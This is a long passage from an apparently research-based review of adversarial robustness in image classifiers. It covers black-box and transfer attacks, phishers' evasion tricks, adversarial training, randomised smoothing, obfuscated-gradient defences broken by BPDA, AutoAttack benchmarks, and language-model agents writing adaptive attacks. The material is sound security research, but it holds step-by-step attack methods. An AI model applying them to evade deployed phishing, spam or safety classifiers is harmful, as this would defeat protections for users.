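1. Search along the line between the misclassified image and the original for the point where the label changes. By halving the interval each time, ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth of the line's length.
2. Make small random moves from that point. Count a direction as +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and average the directions with these signs.
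3. Take a larger step in the average direction, which leads further into the wrong class.
4. Return to step 1 with the new image, and stop when the distance is small enough or the queries run out.

Step 2 approximates the direction perpendicular to the boundary, much as NES approximates the gradient.

### What changes in the threat model

All these attacks assume the attacker knows less about the model, but they normally keep the same limit on changes to the image. Square Attack and PGD, for example, search the same set of perturbations when both use ε = 8/255. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump pass through images that look nothing like the original, but researchers count the attack as successful only if the final image is within ε. A certificate that rules out every successful change within that distance therefore applies to any attack that obeys the limit, whether or not it uses the gradient.

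A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so extra knowledge can't make the best available attack weaker. It mainly makes the attack faster. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that the gradient showed which positions in a file were important, and that testing more candidates at each step helped only up to a point. The paper suggests that an attacker without gradients could pick candidates at random and otherwise proceed the same way.

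In *SoK*, a study of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) recommend measuring both the number of queries an attack makes and how long it runs on the attacker's own computer. Some attacks could achieve notably higher success rates if they ran for longer.

### Transfer between hardened systems

Keeping a defence private gives less protection if attacks developed against public defences also work on it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* for two families of defence. The first is classifiers trained on attacked images. The second is purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Some purifiers blur or compress the image, while others use a diffusion model, an image generator that adds noise and then removes it.

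The attacker had full knowledge of one system, the surrogate, and could not query the target. In the main tests, the attacker could change each of 500 ImageNet-type photographs by up to 4/255, and any wrong label counted as a success. Research on transfer often allows 16/255, but Wang and colleagues argue that changes that large may damage the picture enough to confuse many models, even if they share no particular weakness. Between undefended classifiers, the most successful of seven attacks transferred 71.9% of the time at 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255.

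The attack on purifiers ran PGD on a purifier and classifier together. Many purifiers are partly random, so each step averaged the loss over five runs. The surrogate purifier was DDIM, a fast diffusion method that uses three denoising steps. Examples made with it defeated eight other purifiers between 58.0% and 96.2% of the time.

| Surrogate | Target | Successful transfers at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
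| Undefended ResNet-50 | Three other undefended classifiers | 2.8% on average |
| Undefended ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.4% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Undefended ResNet-50 | 5.6% |
| Each of four adversarially trained classifiers | The other three | 5.8% on average |
| DDIM purifier | Eight other purifiers | 79.5% on average |
| Mean filter, a simple blur | DiffPure, a diffusion purifier | 7.4% |

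All of these attacks use PGD. Wang and colleagues report an average of 80.4% for the purifiers, but that average includes a target with no purifier. Ordinary PGD, which attacks only the classifier, succeeded against the eight purifiers 16.5% of the time. The attack did not cause all of the errors, since the purifiers also made the classifier mislabel about 7% of unattacked images.

A larger qualification is that the surrogate and the target used the same undefended ResNet-50 behind the purifier, so the attacker knew the target's classifier completely and lacked only its purifier. Wang and colleagues chose this setting to isolate the effect of the purifiers, and they point out that a shared classifier does not guarantee transfer. Examples made with the mean filter rarely defeated DiffPure, while those made with DDIM did so 63.6% of the time. These results are good evidence that purifiers share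 weaknesses, but they don't show that an attacker could defeat a system whose classifier is also private.

Transferred attacks succeeded much less often against adversarially trained classifiers. Their success rates ranged from 1.4% to 13.6%, compared with 14.2% to 42.0% when the attacker had full knowledge of the target. Wang and colleagues divide the transfer rate by the white-box rate to adjust for the target's own strength. For example, attacks built using a hardened Swin-B fooled a hardened ViT-B 13.6% of the time, about a third of the 42.0% white-box rate. By this measure, the hardened classifiers share weaknesses, but most transferred attacks still failed. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, the average transfer rate rose to 37.2%.

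Whether an attack transferred between classifiers depended more on how they were trained than on their architecture. An attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 almost never fooled a hardened ResNet-50. To find out why, the researchers marked each colour value in an image according to whether the gradient there was positive, negative or close to zero. These maps overlapped for pairs of hardened classifiers but hardly at all for other pairs. The choice of surrogate purifier also mattered. A perturbation made with a weak purifier may rely on details that a stronger one removes, whereas using DDIM forces the attacker to find changes that are more likely to survive.

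Systems that answer questions about images showed the same pattern. In one case, adversarial examples made with one hardened visual encoder succeeded against a different hardened encoder 11.6% of the time. A white-box attack on the second encoder did only slightly better, at 12.8%. Both systems used the same language model, which the attacker knew.

Wang and colleagues warn that stronger attacks may eventually expose the adversarially trained family as well, but their experiments do not test this. They also did not study transfer between the two families.

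### Do attackers need to keep their changes small?

An attacker who doesn't need the gradient may not need a small perturbation either. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make imperceptible changes, and found no compelling example. A subtle change might help an attacker avoid detection for longer, but an attacker who can't find one can usually make a more obvious change or start from another image.

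Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that compares the stream with the original broadcast. Viewers want the stream to get through and will put up with cropping or a wide border. Pirates already use such methods, and some film a television screen. Spammers who put advertisements into images design the whole picture to evade the filter, so it has no original to resemble.

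Gilmer and colleagues also criticise the field's most popular example, a stop sign altered so slightly that only a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker can make the car miss the sign by putting a bag over it or knocking it over, which requires no machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so designers must make the car safe when it sees no sign.

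The attacker may not have to alter any images. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier makes a mistake. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's analysis mislabels 6.4% of ordinary test images, so an attacker who can use any picture would need about 16 attempts on average. A more accurate model would take longer to fool this way, even if it had no resistance to small perturbations.

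Gilmer and colleagues tried another simple attack on the hardened handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained. At the time, nobody had broken this defence within its ℓ∞ limit. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line across the digit at a random angle and sent the image to the network. Half of the time they found an error within six queries, without using the network's weights or training data.

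*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also considers it unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems.

### What documented attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of how attackers behave. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In a later talk, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had found no evidence in the database of a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

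They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to recognise logos, login forms and other features in screenshots. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and gave uncertain results for 9,174 connected with the 40 most imitated domains. The researchers inspected about 4,600 of these screenshots to find 100 that might be adversarial examples.

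They found simple tricks in those 100 pages. Twenty-five changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 cropped part of the picture. Others stretched, replaced or left out the logo, and some combined several methods. Phishers have used similar tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in images. Because these tricks still work, Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that the attackers computed gradients.

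The sample can't rule this out. It contains only pages the detector was uncertain about, while a successful gradient-based attack might have made it confident that a page was harmless. The researchers also selected the 100 pages by eye, which is a poor way to find changes designed to be invisible. They acknowledge that they can't prove how an attacker made a page. The study is good evidence that crude methods work against a deployed image classifier, but much weaker evidence that attackers don't use sophisticated ones.

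Facebook's spam defences show why query-based attacks may be difficult in practice. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, one layer looks for automated activity, and others check how the user gained access and whether the account behaves normally. Classifiers examine the content only after these checks. An attacker who sends thousands of slightly different images may fail at the first layer. Blocked attackers typically don't learn which layer stopped them, and the same image may get different responses on different occasions. HopSkipJump uses the label to determine which side of the boundary an image is on, so unexplained or inconsistent responses would make it much less reliable.

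A 2021 competition gave attackers better conditions. Contestants had to modify ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors, which returned a probability for each submission. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector:

| Final rank | Queries | What is known about the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Expert changes to the page's code, over 42 days |
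| 2 | 343 | Not described |
| 3 | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated |

The winners had planned to train a substitute model but dropped the idea because it would take too many queries. Their knowledge of web pages let them succeed with fewer than five queries for each combination of page and detector. But two people worked on the task until the last day, while the fourth team probably spent little human effort on its thousands of queries. A query count alone would greatly understate the work behind the winners' attack.

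Attackers may prefer simple methods for economic reasons. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who says that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving recognisable traces, not optimising an adversarial example. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that threat models include the cost of an attack, counting human work as well as queries and computing time.

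Published demonstrations are not a reliable guide to what criminals do. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews alleged real-world attacks, mainly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. In some, academics attacked production systems without malicious intent, and others would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. Papernot and colleagues' attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google were also research, on models they had created in their own accounts. These attacks show that the method can work on a commercial service, but not that criminals have used it.

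In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of concrete evidence that intruders have used gradients, and adds no new cases.

### The case for the standard threat model

The standard threat model makes robustness measurable. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solving it would also help with harder problems, according to a later paper by Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow. A program can do the scoring, whereas in the phishing study two researchers had to look through thousands of screenshots to find 100 useful cases. Ease of measurement is a good reason to study the problem, but it isn't evidence that criminals attack this way.

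The standard threat model also follows Kerckhoffs' principle in assuming that the attacker knows everything about the classifier. A classifier that resists every change within ε does so whether the attacker has its weights, a substitute model or only its output labels. But this assumption covers the worst case only for what the attacker knows, not for how much they can change the image. The phishers apparently knew little about the detector and had great freedom to change their pages. Blurring a dark logo on a white page can change colour values near its edges by far more than eight steps, so a guarantee at 8/255 would not cover it.

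Another argument is that a classifier that fails this test is unlikely to pass a harder one. This holds for an attacker who controls every pixel. If the attacker can make any change that preserves the content, those changes include shifting pixels by up to eight brightness steps, so accuracy under the wider attack can't be higher than robust accuracy at 8/255. The argument is weaker for an attacker who must print a sign, because a camera may not reproduce such fine changes. It also assumes the attacker finds the worst possible change, which an attacker who guesses may never do.

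Whether hardening a classifier is worthwhile then depends partly on how often such attacks occur. If a fraction p of inputs are attacks within the standard limit, overall accuracy is

(1 − p) × ordinary accuracy + p × accuracy under attack.

Suppose that an undefended model labels 98% of ordinary images correctly and none under attack. The best hardened model in Bunzel's analysis labels 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The hardened model has higher overall accuracy only if attacks make up more than about 5.5% of inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison, in which one hardened model became preferable when attacks made up 7.1% of inputs. The 7.1% figure comes from a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack on the hardened model would raise it.

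Goodfellow's co-authors argue that a defence should count as less secure if it causes more mistakes on ordinary images. Goodfellow disagrees, replying that it also matters whether attackers can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against many models. FGSM examples are a tiny share of all possible images, yet an attacker can produce them at will. He recommends testing models under conditions as close as possible to those of actual use, because assuming that attackers are always present is as unrealistic as assuming that they never are.

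The phishing study can't be used to estimate p, because Apruzzese and colleagues had no reliable way to recognise a gradient-based attack. They did not confirm any, and they suggest developing forensic methods to determine how an attacker made a suspicious image.

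## What do the defences achieve, and how is that measured?

The value of hardening a classifier depends partly on how many attacks it then withstands and how much accuracy it loses on unaltered images. The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked versions of its training images. Randomised smoothing makes each prediction much slower but comes with a proof that changes to the image below a certain size won't alter the prediction. Many other defences turned out to stop only the attacks their designers had tried.

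### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues instead looked for weights that keep the average loss low after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the problem for CIFAR-10 as

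min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the weights, f_θ for the network with those weights, L for the cross-entropy loss, and E for the average over labelled images (x, y). The attacker solves the inner problem and the training program solves the outer one. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so PGD supplies an approximate answer. With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues use for smaller datasets, a basic training step goes as follows:

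1. Take 1,024 labelled images from the training set.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run ten steps of PGD on each image from a random start, with a step size of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255.
3. Run the attacked images through the network and calculate the loss for their original, correct labels.
4. Calculate the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
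5. Discard the attacked images and start again with the next batch.

The program needs new attacks at each training step because every update changes the network, and an image that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. The attacks must also be strong, since training on one-step FGSM examples leaves a network vulnerable to PGD. But strong attacks take a lot of computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much as an ordinary one.

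Many recent models use a variant called TRADES. Its loss is the network's error on the unaltered image plus a constant, β, times the difference between its outputs on the unaltered and attacked versions. A larger β usually makes the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. The best value depends on the architecture. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports results for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches. Raising β from 3 to 6 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.35% to 93.07% and also slightly lowered accuracy under attack.

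### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The linear cat classifier from earlier shows why hardening can reduce ordinary accuracy. For a linear classifier, the exact solution to the inner problem is to lower the score for the correct class by ε‖w‖₁. Suppose again that the score averages 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs, and that all 3,072 colour values contribute equally. Each value then differs from the midpoint between cats and dogs by only about four brightness steps on average, while an attacker can move it by eight. Each weight therefore lets the attacker lower the correct class's score by more than the weight adds to it on average. Adversarial training would shrink all the weights to zero, leaving a classifier that does no better than guessing because its output no longer depends on the picture. If the attacker could move each value by only two steps, the same weights would be worth keeping.

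Real photographs also contain patterns that survive an attack, so a hardened network can keep some of its accuracy. Bunzel compared 186 hardened models with ordinary ones. The fairest comparison, available for only 90 of the hardened models, matches each with an ordinary network of exactly the same design. In these pairs, the hardened models are less accurate on ordinary images by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. The average gap is 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. These averages include many old models.

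The best recent models lose less accuracy. On the RobustBench leaderboard, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a common design in this field, correctly labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images, while a hardened network of the same design labels 92.44%. But the hardened network trained on 20 million extra synthetic images, so this comparison understates the accuracy lost to hardening. The best ordinary classifier of any design in Bunzel's data scores 99.5% on CIFAR-10.

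### Randomised smoothing

A network that survives PGD may still fail against a better attack. Randomised smoothing avoids this uncertainty by providing a certificate. The defender builds a second classifier g from a classifier f. To label an image, the defender makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy, and runs the copies through f. g outputs the label that f gives most often.

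Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common label, A, to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g's label stays the same under every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ takes a probability and returns the value that a standard normal variable falls below with that probability, which is 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is (0.5 / 2) × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

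The proof works because an attacker who moves the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, so the proportions of f's answers can't change abruptly, however erratic f may be on single images. The worst possible f has flat boundaries at right angles to δ. For that f, a move of length r changes the two probabilities to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ).

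In the example, a move of 0.32 leaves A with a probability of 0.74 and the runner-up with 0.26. At 0.64 both have a probability of 0.5, and the guarantee ends. For any other f, label A stays ahead for every move shorter than 0.64.

This argument doesn't depend on f's design or the attacker's method, so it works for large networks. But it requires p_A and p_B, which the defender has to estimate by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.91. A hundred times as much computing therefore increases the radius by only about half, and the certificate still has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

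A larger σ increases the radius for the same probabilities. But noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 128 brightness steps, enough to hide much of a picture. The defender has to train f on noisy images, and even then f misses detail that an ordinary classifier would use.

The certificate also uses ℓ2 distance, while the most popular benchmarks use ℓ∞. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, a radius of 0.64 covers slightly less than three brightness steps per value. For a 224 by 224 photograph, it covers less than half a step.

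### Why many defences failed

Defensive distillation had hidden the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found the same problem in most of the new defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined the nine defences (eight in the paper's first version) whose designers claimed white-box security without a proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

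"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes three kinds of obfuscated gradient. A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains an operation with abrupt jumps. A stochastic gradient varies because the defence makes random choices, so a single calculation gives an unreliable direction. Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when the defence runs a long series of computations, and the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows uncontrollably as it is calculated back through them.

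| Defence | What it does | Gradient problem | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations, ImageNet | Reworks the picture, for example by compressing it | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, CIFAR-10 | Looks for unusual activity inside the network | Shattered | 5% |
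| Stochastic activation pruning, CIFAR-10 | Switches off units at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Changes the picture's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Moves the image towards more typical pictures | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, MNIST | Substitutes the closest image that a generator can make | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
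| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Trains on PGD examples | None found | 47% |

The datasets and limits differ between rows, so the rows do not form a ranking. The ImageNet attacks were also targeted, which makes the two zeros there more striking.

Thermometer encoding shows how such a defence can appear to work. With ten levels, a colour value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.69. Because small changes usually leave the code the same, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The designers tried an attack suited to these codes and reported 50% accuracy for the encoding alone, or 80% with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to calculate the network's output, but a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy for the encoding alone to 1% at ε = 0.015, half the limit at which the designers had reported 50%.

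Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is simplest against a defence that cleans an image before classifying it. The cleaned image closely resembles the original, so the attacker calculates the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and uses it as the gradient for the original. The resulting direction is slightly wrong, but good enough for the attack to work over many steps.

Against a defence that uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random choices, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Against a defence with a long internal computation, the attacker can sometimes express the image in terms of other variables, chosen so that the computation leaves the image unchanged, and optimise those variables instead.

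All three are adaptive attacks, since each depends on knowing how the particular defence works. Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on ε still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none.

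The published results for thermometer encoding already contained one of these signs. Examples transferred from another network reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. A white-box attacker can always use transferred examples, so the white-box test must have been too weak.

Adversarial training passed all these checks, and it was the only defence in the first version of the study that did not depend on obfuscated gradients. Researchers continued to publish other defences that failed. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

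### AutoAttack and RobustBench

An adaptive attack takes expert work, and two experts may produce attacks of different strength. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, is a fixed set of attacks that anyone can run without tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, untargeted. This version of PGD shortens its steps when the loss stops rising and goes back to the best image so far.
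- Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), targeted.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary, targeted, which looks for the closest image across a class boundary, much as DeepFool does.
- Square Attack, the random search that needs no gradient.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Using different kinds of attack matters because a defence that stops one kind by accident is less likely to stop the others. Square Attack, for example, can succeed where a gradient is missing.

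The DLR loss deals with the trick that made defensive distillation look strong. In its simplest form it is

DLR = −(Z_y − max over i ≠ y of Z_i) / (Z_(1) − Z_(3)),

where Z_y is the logit of the true class, and Z_(1) and Z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. The targeted version uses the chosen class in place of the best wrong one and has a slightly different denominator. If the true class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100, which would make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, leaves the DLR loss at −0.5.

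RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every model in its main leaderboards. No fixed attack suits every defence, so Croce and colleagues restrict which models they accept. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output for the same image, and classify without an optimisation loop. These rules exclude the designs that most often cause the three gradient problems, with an exception for defences that come with a proof, such as randomised smoothing. Croce and colleagues call adaptive evaluation valuable but very time-consuming and impossible to standardise, and argue that these restrictions make it unnecessary for an accurate estimate of robustness.

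The leaderboard's entries show that this is only partly true. The leaderboard has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy anyone has found. The two figures match for most models. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* describes a defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, and its accuracy falls from 18.50% to 7.40% under a longer attack. The accuracy of another defence, based on differential equations, falls from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker adds examples made with the model its designers built it on.

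MeanSparse, which briefly held the record, takes a finished, adversarially trained network and flattens small variations in its internal features around their average. Applied to the record-holding CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues, it raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that combined Auto-PGD with BPDA then reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. Another CIFAR-10 model rose from 71.07% to 72.08% with MeanSparse, then fell to 68.94% under the new attack. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench reports a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, again just below the unmodified network. In all three cases, MeanSparse appeared to help because it made the original attack harder to run, but it did not make the network more resistant. The 75.28% in Bunzel's analysis is therefore too high, and an attacker can change the prediction for at least 20 images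 in every hundred, not 18.

### Current scores

The original CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in 2018, so better attacks have since lowered the figure by only about three points.

Later models improved on it through better training and more data. A network of the same design, WideResNet-34-10, reaches 57.09% on RobustBench with a newer loss function and no extra images. The larger gains since then have come with synthetic training images from diffusion models. Wu and colleagues trained one vision transformer on different mixtures of original and synthetic images and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD. It scored 56.85% with only the original CIFAR-10 images and 73.77% when nine in ten were synthetic.

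| Test | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% (adaptive attack) | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | ViT-L/2, a vision transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

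The first row shows the best result on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks that network first, and Bunzel notes that RobustBench's newest models date from 2024. ViT-L/2 has a higher score, but Wu and colleagues measured it themselves and it is not on the leaderboard. That score is also a large advance for transformers on this dataset, as the best transformer from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) scores 57.58%.

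The ImageNet figure needs more caution because it comes from AutoAttack alone. Adaptive attacks lowered the scores of MeanSparse models by 2.2 to 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and they may do the same on ImageNet. For a comparison with human judgements, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report results for four hardened ImageNet models without MeanSparse. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, a Swin-L scores 62.3%, a ConvNeXt-L 60.1%, a ViT-B/16 49.7% and a ResNet-101 42.2%. The Swin-L scores 79.7% on ordinary images. These figures come from a random sample of 1,000 images, so the margin of error for the Swin-L is about three points either way.

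A model trained on far more data may already do better. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a very large transformer, trained on about a billion web images, that beat the earlier ImageNet record by 11.4 percentage points. If that record was the 59.56% that led RobustBench before MeanSparse, the new model reached about 71%. The leaderboard's best model in Bunzel's ImageNet data reaches 62.12%, and all but one of the 30 models in that data had no extra training data.

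### How far can scaling go?

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* notes that the best models tend to be very large ones from industrial laboratories, and asks how long computing power can continue to drive progress. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to answer this for CIFAR-10. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the main formula becomes

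L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite.

According to the formula, the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data its designers had used. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million and scored 71.59%, almost a point more than that network. Their record of 73.71% came from a larger network, more data and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

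The long-range forecast is that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Matching human accuracy, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. That is close to a billion times the computing behind the record, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude can easily be wrong, and this one assumes WideResNets and the training methods of 2024. It is a good argument against relying on scale alone, but it doesn't rule out progress from new methods.

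To find out why the curve levels off, the researchers examined the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each one. They judged 727 to be invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed its original class. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, people also failed to recognise a horse after an attack changed each colour value by at most eight steps.

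This weakens the benchmark's underlying assumption that a change within ε preserves the true label. If people would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement is suggestive, but there were only three raters, all from the research team. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, so the human figure does not measure how accurate people would be against attacks designed to fool people.

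Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the invalid images, which raises their network's score to 79.49%. That score is probably too high, because AutoAttack may have changed some photographs more than necessary. A smaller change might have fooled the network while leaving the object clear. A fairer test would search for such a change before excluding a photograph.

*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* also finds that robustness improves slowly with scale. Ten times more data lowered attackers' success by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger lowered it by about 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected data did better than others trained on much larger collections. The tests include changes of artistic style, so these percentages are not comparable with the scores at 8/255.

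### Can AI agents do the attacking?

If software could write adaptive attacks, researchers would have less reason to settle for a standard attack. AutoAdvExBench measures how well agents based on language models can write adaptive attacks. The agent receives the paper and code for a defence and has to produce images that defeat it. A program can easily check success by running the images through the defended classifier.

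Carlini and colleagues began with 612,495 research papers and narrowed them down to 211 suitable defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run, even after several hours of work. They ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers, and added 24 defences from a course for beginners, each rewritten to be as simple as possible.

An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The agent that did best on the real implementations broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Many of the exercises implement ideas from published defences, so much of the difference probably comes from the difficulty of working with long, untidy research code. Breaking an implementation in the benchmark doesn't prove that the defence itself is ineffective, because some implementations are simplified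 or use poor settings.

These results date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Published attacks exist for some of the defences, and a model may have seen them in training. Carlini and colleagues considered this a minor problem because success rates were low and giving an agent the relevant attack paper barely helped. That reasoning weakens as agents improve, and new defences would then make a better test.

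### What a robust accuracy or a certificate asserts

The figure of 73.71% means that the network labels 7,371 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly and AutoAttack found no way to change those labels by moving each colour value at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A different attack within the same limit may succeed on some of those images, so the figure is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against all such attacks. For new photographs of the same kind, the figure is an estimate with a sampling error of about 0.9 percentage points either way. The result at 8/255 does not guarantee the same accuracy at 9/255.

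An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, but a certificate proves that there is none within a given perturbation limit. One small network on RobustBench scores 32.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and its designers proved that 32.24% of the images are safe at that limit, so its exact robust accuracy must lie between the two. The trade-off is that the network labels only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

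Each certificate applies to a single image. In the smoothing example, it guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within an ℓ2 distance of 0.64, apart from a small chance of sampling error. That label may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy at a stated radius, which is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and with a certificate at least that large. If a slight rotation or a sticker moves the image further than 0.64, the certificate no longer applies, even if a person would see the same object.

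## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to another?

A guarantee for one perturbation set covers a second set only if the first contains the second. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cat and keeps that label for every altered version in set A. If set B lies entirely inside A, the classifier also withstands every change in B. If B includes an image outside A, the classifier may mislabel that image without violating the guarantee. Researchers therefore have to test whether a hardened model also withstands changes outside the set it was hardened against, and their results range from substantial carry-over to a hardened model that does worse than an ordinary one.

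### How much one set covers of another

An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 limit lets an attacker put the whole change into a single colour value, so the ℓ∞ guarantee covers all changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.031, but not all longer ones. The usual ℓ2 test on CIFAR-10 allows a length of 0.5, about 16 times as much.

An ℓ2 guarantee also covers little of the ℓ∞ set. On CIFAR-10, a guarantee at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 2.3 steps on the 255-step pixel scale.

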